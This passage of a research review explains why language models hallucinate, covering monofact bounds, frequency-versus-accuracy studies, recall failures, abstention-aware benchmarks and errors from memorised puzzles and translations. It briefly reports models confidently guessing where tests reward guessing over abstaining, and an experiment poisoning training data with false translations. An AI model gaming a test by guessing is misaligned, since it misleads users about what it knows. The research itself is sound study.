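Here err is the share of the model's output that is false or otherwise invalid, and err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold, as the gap between the share of real text that consists of accepted statements and the share of the model's output that does.

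The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half design of the test. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The model can also reject valid statements. If the valid statements it rejects make up 40% of real text, they make up 20% of the test. About 40% of a calibrated model's output must then be statements below the threshold. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of that 40% must be errors.

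For a single unfamiliar person, the bound is almost exact. A model that has no information about the person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. Its calibration error is zero, so the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

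Kalai and colleagues also explain why pre-training should make δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities slightly would lower its loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will have made it by the time its loss reaches a minimum.

Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result for a whole population. If 20% of the birthday facts in the pre-training data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact theorem gives a slightly lower bound, because it subtracts terms that, at 99% confidence, shrink slowly as the training data grows. These terms take about 12 percentage points off the 20% with a million training examples, and about 2 points with 100 million. With 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model must have an error rate of at least 18.0%, and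 Kalai and colleagues describe a learning method that achieves 20.1% or less.

The 2025 theorem also fixes a weakness in the 2024 bound. Birthdays have 364 false dates for every true one, so the 300r term in the 2024 bound is 0.82 at 99% confidence, which cancels the lower limit. The corresponding term in the 2025 theorem is only 2/364, about half a percentage point.

### Experiments that change the monofact rate

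In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in PNAS in February 2026), Miao and Kearns tested these relationships by controlling how often each fact appears. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from a film database: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model trained on 10,000 of these lists and then generated 10,000 of its own. A bigram model can easily produce a false list. For example, it chooses the year based only on the genre, so it may give a film the year of another film in the same genre.

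As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Because hallucination stayed well below the monofact rate, this result is consistent with the theorem only if miscalibration accounted for most of the difference. Miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns warn against treating the bound as an equation, because the strength of each relationship varied considerably with the model and the data.

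They then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, language models from 2019, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name and six other attributes, such as birth date and employer, in varied wordings. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. T5-small, the smallest model, learned faster and hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once, and the other models generally did too.

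In the next experiment, the researchers deliberately raised miscalibration while keeping the original monofact rate fixed. They trained T5-small normally for two-thirds of the run on data with a monofact rate of 27.65%, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times for the rest. Hallucination fell by about 40%, while the model's error rate when asked to complete specific facts stayed about the same as before the repetition began. Without the repetition, that error rate kept falling slowly, but hallucination remained higher.

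The timing mattered, and it mattered differently for each type of model:

| Model | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Little or no effect on hallucination | Less hallucination |
| GPT-2 medium and large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination |

Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect on any of the models. The 40% figure comes from T5, which has separate parts for reading its input and writing its output. Most later chatbots use a single network for both, as GPT-2 does. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs absorb repeated data differently, but did not test this.

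Over-weighting some facts can reduce false output by shrinking its share of the total. Suppose 70% of a model's output is facts it has seen and 30% is unseen statements. Training then multiplies the weight of a few seen facts by ten, raising them from 5 parts in 100 to 50 parts in 145. The unseen statements still have 30 parts, but these now make up 21% of the output. The model produces unseen statements less often, though it has learned nothing more about the unseen facts. Miao and Kearns give a similar explanation, which they call confidence redistribution.

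A drawback is that, in the same calculation, the repeated facts' share of the output rises from 5% to 34%. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that a model could focus too heavily on whatever its developers repeat. They also note that developers normally remove duplicates to prevent overfitting, and that heavy repetition might damage a model's ability to learn general rules, such as those of arithmetic. Their experiments did not test for such damage.

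Miao and Kearns measured hallucination by counting false statements in text that the model wrote freely, where it can stay with familiar facts. When someone asks about a particular person, the model can't choose the subject. If that person was missing from the training data, repeating other people's biographies during training does not supply the answer.

The published paper lists two reviewers whose initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala, and its acknowledgments thank both for discussions. The experiments are therefore not a fully independent test of the theory, although the researchers are from another institution.

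### Where the bound stops applying

The monofact rate is informative only for arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make errors about sums. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors about facts that are not arbitrary to poor models. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning first, spelled the word and correctly counted one.

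Many facts are partly predictable, falling between a sum, which follows from a rule, and a birthday, which is arbitrary. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model that learns the pattern may correctly guess a lunch it has not seen. The regularity assumption then fails, and the true minimum hallucination rate may be lower.

The bound also applies separately to each kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about what people ate, where and why might contain a fact that appears only once. A model would then hallucinate in about half of such statements. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, in catalogues and reference lists, so the theory does not explain why models have often invented them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

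The assumption of independent draws is a problem for small, edited collections. A company handbook states most of its rules exactly once, so its monofact rate may be close to 100%. But its editors tried to include every rule and avoid repetition, so the high rate does not mean that nearly all the company's rules are missing from it. Removing duplicates from a corpus can also raise the rate. Keeping a single copy of each statement in the birthday list makes all five appear once, which raises the estimate from 30% to 100% though the source has not changed. For a narrow corpus, the monofact rate can therefore be a poor guide to what is missing.

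Prompts can lower or raise the error rate. If the prompt contains the relevant fact, the model doesn't have to invent one. But a prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", an example from Kalai and Vempala, may have no true completion. The 2025 theorem covers prompts but assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training data. If 20% of questions in the training data concern people who appear once, about 20% of similar future questions will concern people the model has never seen. If users ask only about unfamiliar people, however, a model that always answers will nearly always be wrong.

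The 2025 theorem also allows the answer "I don't know". A calibrated base model gives that answer about as often as it appears in the training text, which may not match how often the model lacks the fact. The singleton rate does not count these answers. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models, because a model can avoid errors by abstaining, as the lookup table in the previous section does.

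Their limit does not apply to a model whose calibration has changed in later training. As evidence of such a change, they cite GPT-4, a 2023 model whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This is a different kind of calibration from the one in the theorem. Losing calibration also makes a lower hallucination rate possible but does not guarantee it. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain after later training largely to tests that reward guessing.

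### Unseen statements that turn out to be true

A scientific discovery is also a statement missing from the training data, but it is true. Under the original assumptions, a model would almost never produce one, because a true unseen statement looks no more plausible than a false one. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They relax this regularity assumption by adding a "frontier" of candidates that the existing data makes plausible without settling whether they are true. Beyond the frontier, the assumption still holds.

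If each frontier candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, then

α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries ÷ expected frontier hallucinations ≤ β/(1 − β)

When α and β are both 0.5, a model makes one discovery for every hallucination on the frontier, and when both are 0.1, it makes nine hallucinations there for every discovery. Under the same theory, the probability that a well-calibrated model makes a discovery is at most about β times the monofact rate. The lower limit on that probability is about α times the monofact rate, reduced further by the share of new output that falls beyond the frontier. A high monofact rate therefore allows for both discoveries and hallucinations.

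Uzunoglu and colleagues estimate the share beyond the frontier by counting the false answers that occur only once among repeated samples from the model. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) argue that a Good–Turing count of this kind measures how varied a batch of output is, not how much valid knowledge remains undiscovered.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the prediction by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose materials with requested properties. The training materials came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. A model made a discovery if it named a material's exact formula. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b's success rate rose from 21.3% at a monofact rate of 0% to 27.8% at 100%. Discovery also rose with the monofact rate for Gemma 3 12B, and in a second task, editing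 DNA sequences.

However, the experiments use "monofact" in a different sense from the theorem. In the materials task, it means a set of chemical elements that appears in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide would count as the same set because both contain only hydrogen and oxygen. In the DNA task, it means a sequence with no close match in the training data. The results show that examples from rare groups help a model find new answers, but the experiments do not directly test the effect of facts seen once. Discovery still rose when every training set had 10,000 examples from the same number of element sets and only the share of sets with a single example changed, so greater variety alone does not explain the gain.

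Hallucination rose alongside discovery on unseen materials from the same 2024 database, but not on the 2025 materials. There, 98–99% of the model's answers were new at every monofact rate, so a higher rate replaced some false answers with true ones without producing more new answers.

These results came from a single pass through the training data. When the researchers ran the second stage of fine-tuning for three or five epochs, calibration error increased with the monofact rate, but discovery no longer increased with it. The extra passes helped when few examples came from rare groups, but a single pass worked best when most examples came from rare groups.

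## How closely errors follow the frequency of facts in the training data

The monofact bound gives a minimum error rate for a whole class of facts, such as birthdays, but it cannot predict which birthdays a model will get wrong. If having too few examples causes errors, models should make them mainly on facts that rarely appear in the training data. Researchers have tested this on real models since 2022. Counting how often a fact appears is difficult because a corpus of hundreds of billions of words may express it in dozens of ways. Each study therefore uses a proxy that is easier to count, and the strength of the link between frequency and errors depends partly on the proxy.

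### Documents and page views

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They found the mentions by running an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of text.

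Each model received four sample questions with answers, followed by a test question, and its reply had to match an accepted answer exactly. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the accuracy of the largest model, BLOOM-176B, rose from 25% to more than 55% as the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this 176-billion-parameter model was over four times as accurate as a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

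The count is rough. The researchers took 300 questions and read one of the counted documents for each. Only 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant, so a count of ten may mean that only three or four documents state the fact. The results cover rare facts but not facts absent from the training data, because the researchers dropped every question with a count of zero as a probable entity linker error.

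Accuracy also correlated overall with how often the subject and the answer were mentioned, counted separately. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count correlated with accuracy.

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, estimated how often the web discusses a subject from the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article, rather than by searching a corpus. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is, and many of the subjects are obscure. GPT-3, the strongest of the ten models they tested, answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo 20B answered 25% correctly overall and 16% of those 4,000. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects.

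The correlation between page views and correct answers was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Page views therefore predict average accuracy over many questions much better than they predict whether a single answer is correct.

Guessing weakens the correlation. A model can often infer someone's nationality from their name, and "red" is a reasonable guess when a question asks for a colour. Accuracy on questions about which country something is in was high and showed no trend with page views. Correct guesses and hallucinations probably come from the same process, in which the model gives the most plausible value for a subject it knows little about.

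Both studies concluded that no practical increase in model size would solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that good accuracy on rare facts might take a quadrillion parameters. They did not expect more web text to help much either. When they ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others.

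### Counting indirect mentions

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models on English Wikipedia so that they could trace what text each model had processed and when. The models had 170 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained for one to six epochs. Before training, the researchers divided the corpus of 3.6 billion tokens into 10.5 million chunks and labelled the people, places and other entities in each chunk. The labels included indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, an American football club. A search for the club's full name would miss those mentions, while a search for "Buffalo" would also find the city and the animal.

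Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of chunks mentioning both subject and answer predicted which PopQA questions a model would get right better than page views or counts of either entity alone. This was also true of models that other developers had trained on broader data. Gottesman and colleagues' own models answered 7.4% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occur together. Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 chunks, but size made little difference for rarer facts. These results, which rest on a more careful count, support both findings from 2022.

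The researchers also tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model went from a wrong answer to a right one between two tests, and as forgotten if it went the other way. Both learning and forgetting rose with frequency. Forgetting may have risen partly because the model learned more of the frequent facts and so had more of them to forget. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in more than 1,000 chunks and learned 8% of those that appeared in ten or fewer, so frequency alone did not determine which facts it learned or kept.

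Gottesman and colleagues suggest that errors also depend on when a fact appears in training and how the text refers to the entities. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right came more often from chunks that named both entities, instead of calling one "he" or "the 47th president". They did not retrain the model with different wording, so this remains a correlation.

### Counting word sequences

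In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether counts of exact word sequences, which require no entity linker, help to identify hallucinations. They used two RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, because the models' training data is public. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of it and looked up how often short token sequences from each question and answer appeared. In their main analysis, they counted any answer that did not exactly match a reference answer as a hallucination, including abstentions and correct answers with unexpected wording.

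They first checked how well each count separated right answers from wrong ones. They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Counts from the question reached about 0.6 on the two closed-book tests. The model's confidence, defined as the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer, did better on every test.

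The researchers then trained simple classifiers on sets in which half the answers were hallucinations. Adding word counts to the model's confidence raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA, and from 58.8% to 72.7% on a harder test called NQ-Open. The NQ-Open gain is less impressive because a single cut-off on confidence had already reached 64.2%, and results on that test varied widely between runs. When Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement, they found a branch of a decision tree that had isolated 57 outputs. In the examples they print from it, the model had only repeated the label that marks a question in the prompt, rather than stating anything false.

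Exact sequence matches are a poor measure of whether a corpus covers a fact. About 44% of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, including ordinary phrases like "asked king to send him", appear nowhere in the 1.3-trillion-token corpus. A question can therefore contain sequences that are absent from a model's training data even if that data states the answer thousands of times.

### Testing for cause

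Frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways that could explain the results. They usually appear in the training data in more wordings and alongside more related information. Questions about them might also be easier. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human answers and found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the people had the necessary text in front of them, so the comparison shows only that questions about rare facts were not harder to answer by reading.

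Retraining gives more direct evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web corpus. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, so accuracy could not fall much.

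This experiment is good evidence that coverage causes accuracy, but it has two weaknesses. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by examining only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but the overall decline affects those questions too. The effect is also clear only for well-covered facts, so the experiment provides little information about rare facts, where hallucination is most likely.

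Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, kept the entities in the data but changed how often they appeared. They trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with example comparisons, and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Their corpus mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, so a model that picks the name it has seen more often gets this wrong.

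Early in training on ordinary text, the models tended to pick the more frequent name. When the researchers resampled the text so that each country appeared about equally often, this tendency weakened greatly and the models learned to compare areas correctly sooner. Even late in training, models trained on ordinary text were more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent name. OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters went through similar phases, but the researchers only observed their training and did not alter the data.

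Chan and colleagues therefore show that uneven frequencies can cause errors even about well-covered entities, at least in small models that have to choose between two names. Their results and Miao and Kearns's experiments on invented biographies make it unlikely that the link between frequency and errors is a coincidence. These studies do not establish how large the effect is in the biggest models, because retraining one with altered data would be extremely expensive.

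### Errors on facts that the model knows

A model can also be wrong about a fact it has stored. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, looked for cases where a model answered one wording of a question correctly and failed on another. They wrote more than 30,000 prompts about facts in an existing dataset and gave them to Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from 2023. The model correctly completed a sentence about Isaac Barrow's field of expertise with "mathematics". When asked for Barrow's professional field, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information provided.

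The researchers sorted about 200 such failures into wrong entities, uncertain replies and irrelevant replies, and grouped them into four popularity bands by the page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. The mix was almost the same in every band, with 26 to 28 wrong entities among the roughly 50 failures in each.

This finding shows that, once the model has failed on a known fact, popularity has little to do with the kind of failure. It does not show that failures are equally common for popular and obscure subjects. In a separate analysis, Jiang and colleagues found that less popular facts produced more errors, though the relationship was weak. Their definition of hallucination is also broad, since almost half of the sorted cases, including the reply about Barrow, were uncertain or irrelevant rather than false.

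They also examined the model's intermediate layers, the stages of calculation between the prompt and the next token, and converted the state of each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. The right answer reached the top of this ranking in about 78% of cases when the model went on to answer correctly, compared with 31% when it failed. In most of the failures, the model apparently never retrieved the fact, even though another wording of the prompt had shown that the model had stored it.

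### Storage and recall in stronger models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures of recall are now the main source of factual errors. The researchers built a test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles and ran it on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. They can ask a model where Oasis played its first show, or which band played its first show at the Boardwalk. The second is a reverse question, because the article mentions the band before the club.

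They count a fact as encoded, or stored, if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact, typically about 100 words. The model may complete the sentence or answer a question placed after the text, and it must be right in more than half of its gradable attempts on at least one of these tasks. They count a fact as known only if, without that text, the model answers each of two direct and two reverse questions correctly more than half the time.

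The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11–12% when they wrote out intermediate text first ("thinking"). Smaller models had encoded fewer of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

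Calderon and colleagues measured popularity by page views and compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts known without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts known with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model recalls without thinking, which is about 60% for the least-viewed pages and 84% for the most-viewed. Differences in encoding account for only 3 or 4 points of that 24-point gap, and differences in recall account for the rest. On this account, frequency matters mainly because it makes a stored fact easier to retrieve.

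These results also weaken the case for the pessimism of 2022 about rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts from little-viewed pages, and current models have far fewer than a quadrillion parameters. The comparison is loose, however, because the tests differ and a fact from a little-viewed Wikipedia page may still appear in many training documents.

The definitions of "encoded" and "known" explain part of the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others. It would pass at least one encoding task for 99% of facts and answer all four questions for only 66%, even though recall was no harder. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so this calculation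 exaggerates the effect. The definitions also do not explain the difference between popular and obscure facts, because Calderon and colleagues judged both groups by the same rules.

Another concern is that 100 words of context may help a model guess the answer instead of remembering it. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, and they have some evidence that their measure detects real storage. When models designed for thinking used it, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not otherwise know, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If the measure mostly reflected good guessing from context, this gap would probably be smaller.

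The direction of a question also affected recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When models could choose the answer from four options, they did at least about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, which suggests that they had stored the connection but could not always produce the name. Rephrasing a question without reversing it had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. This contrasts with the failures Jiang and colleagues found in Llama 2, perhaps because the newer models handle changes of wording better.

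Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that other sources may give different results. Their conclusion that storage is nearly complete applies to facts that the training data almost certainly contained. A private company's handbook or an unknown person's birthday may not be in the pre-training data at all, in which case the model has nothing to recall.

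### Low accuracy and hallucination

Most of these studies measured accuracy, which counts "I don't know" and a confident falsehood as the same failure. Kandpal and colleagues included an answer with every sample question in the prompt, so the models had no example of an abstention. Calderon and colleagues instructed models to give only a short answer, and fewer than 5% of replies were partly right, unverifiable or missing. When those models failed, they nearly always gave a wrong answer. A different prompt or training could have produced more abstentions with the same stored facts.

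*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that separates wrong answers from abstentions. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer lowers the score but an abstention does not. The test does not sort questions by how often the training data states the answer, so it measures performance on difficult facts in general, not rare ones in particular.

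Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, published the first results in November 2025. Even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision from October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, but the top model, Claude Fable 5.2, still scores 67 on it. Across 86 models, scores on the published questions were almost identical to scores on the unpublished ones, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the improvement.

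Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% wrongly, which leaves about 9% for abstentions and partly correct answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. These figures put Claude Fable 5.2's rate at roughly 57%, or 12 out of 21. Although the model gives few wrong answers overall, more than half of its responses that are not correct are wrong answers.

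Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, so it gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all the questions. Its net score is no higher than 64, so it can answer no more than about two-thirds of them correctly. It therefore gives fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.2 and far fewer wrong ones. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%. A model of that size can store far fewer facts than the leading models, but it rarely answers these questions wrongly because it usually abstains when it can't answer correctly.

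Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on closed-book factual questions. It gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

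## Familiar training material that overrides the question

A model can answer wrongly because it rarely saw the relevant fact in training, or because it learned something similar very well. The handbook model made the second kind of error when it gave a contractor the notice clause for permanent staff. The question was similar enough to the clause to trigger it, although one important word was different. This kind of error seems closer to overfitting than most, because learning some training examples thoroughly leads directly to a false answer on a new input. Researchers have found such errors when models translate text, solve altered versions of famous puzzles, and answer questions about rare facts that share most of their wording with questions about common ones.

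### Memorised sentences in translation

A translation model sometimes writes a fluent sentence unrelated to the original. For example, one model turned a German sentence about the need for intensive checks into a sentence beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) reports an early direct test of whether small changes to a sentence cause more of these failures if the model has memorised that sentence.

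The researchers trained ten small models, each on a random subset of about 101,000 of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs, so on average about six models had trained on any given pair and four had not. Following Feldman, they measured memorisation counterfactually, by comparing how closely the two groups' translations of a sentence matched the reference translation.

The researchers then took the 100 most memorised training sentences and 100 random ones from the rest. They put a common word in front of each German sentence and had a model translate it again, repeating this with 30 different words. They counted a hallucination if the first translation was reasonably close to the reference and the new one had almost nothing in common with the first. These are the results for three ways of scoring the match when measuring memorisation:

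| Scoring method | Memorised sentences affected | Random sentences affected |
|---|---|---|
| Shared strings of characters | 51 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Shared strings of words | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Exact match of the whole translation | 8 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

The gap shrank as the scoring became coarser, probably because an all-or-nothing match is worse at picking out the most memorised sentences. Even with the finest scoring, adding memorised sentences produced only 431 hallucinations in 3,000 attempts, or about 14%.

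Raunak and colleagues also found that the models concentrated their attention on fewer German words in memorised sentences, with an average entropy (a measure of spread) of 1.85, against 2.70 for random sentences. The last token of the German sentence received 35% of the attention in memorised sentences and 25% in random ones. Earlier studies had found similarly narrow attention in hallucinated translations. This may be because a few words are enough to trigger a memorised translation. The model would then make little use of the rest of the sentence, and an extra word at the start could disrupt the recall. The researchers did not test this explanation by altering the attention.

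The test counts large changes in the translation rather than errors. The memorisation measure favours reference translations that a model could not have worked out from other sentences, and some of these may be loose or wrong. If the extra word stops the model from reproducing a bad translation and it writes a good one instead, the test can count the good one as a hallucination.

For each model, the researchers used the version with the best translation score on held-out text, which amounts to early stopping, so these errors are not overfitting in the strict sense. The memorised sentences were still fragile, but the errors were limited to inputs very close to one of them, so they would barely affect a score averaged over ordinary new sentences.

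In a separate experiment, Raunak and colleagues added wrong translations to the training data by pairing each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German ones. These pairs made up about 12% of the data. One model trained on it translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". The false training data is enough to explain this error.

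### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Larger language models make similar mistakes in reasoning. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, asked models from the LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM families whether one sentence follows from another. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it does not follow from "Ada Brandt visited Paris". The models tended to answer yes if the second sentence was likely to have appeared in their training data, regardless of the first.

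Later studies used puzzles, because the web contains many copies of the famous ones along with their solutions. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to determine whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They cannot, because the counts of the other two colours would both have to reach zero, making the difference between them zero. Each meeting changes the difference between any two counts by 0 or 3, and the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so none of them can reach zero.

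In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 97 well-known puzzles. One changed puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, which makes it easy to solve. Each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, answered correctly but used the original puzzle's argument about differences between the color counts, and never described the simple pairing.

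All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the easy versions of the puzzles than on the originals. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the originals and 19.6% of the easy versions. The newer o3 fell less, from 87.6% to 74.2%. About a fifth of the time, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's.

The easy versions might also have confused the models for reasons unrelated to memory. To check this, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with a new setting and the same logic, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. These are the percentages of correct answers on those 64 puzzles:

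| Model | Original | Easy version | Easy version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better with the new setting, by 5 to 19 percentage points, which is good evidence that the familiar wording caused some of the errors. It did not cause all of them, since the new setting recovered 19 of the 25 points GPT-4o had lost but only 9 of the 27 o1 had lost. The models may also have recalled answers to some of the original puzzles, in which case part of the gap reflects puzzles they could never solve by reasoning. The rewriting itself may have raised scores a little too, because o1 and another model produced the new versions and the researchers edited some of them.

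Other problem sets give similar results. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports a gap of about 60% between models' scores on simple Chinese school problems and their scores on versions with one condition changed. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Eleven models solved the originals almost perfectly but did worse than people on the variants. Prompts that guided the models through the reasoning narrowed this gap but did not close it.

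### How newer models do

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 30 riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. Nine models answered every riddle ten times, with their thinking modes off. They got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. One hundred adults showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

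Some altered riddles are vague. "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" has several reasonable answers, though the researchers tried to accept valid alternatives. Vagueness probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because people did well on the same questions and 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

The researchers also tested memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The table compares five of the models:

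| Model | Riddles reproduced almost word for word | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to answer it correctly, but the less likely it was to get an altered version right. Each increase of one standard deviation in recall of the original multiplied the odds of a correct answer to the altered version by 0.76, which would lower a 50% chance to about 43%.

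This is the clearest evidence that memorising a particular text can harm answers to a similar question. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered 86% of the altered ones correctly, so memorising a riddle makes the error more likely but not inevitable. Fascendini and colleagues did not determine what Gemini does differently.

Thinking before answering seems to help, though not reliably. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on famous probability paradoxes and on disguised versions of them, and the models that did not write out their reasoning did worst. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and the contestant should then switch. Several models also recommended switching in a variant where the contestant should not.

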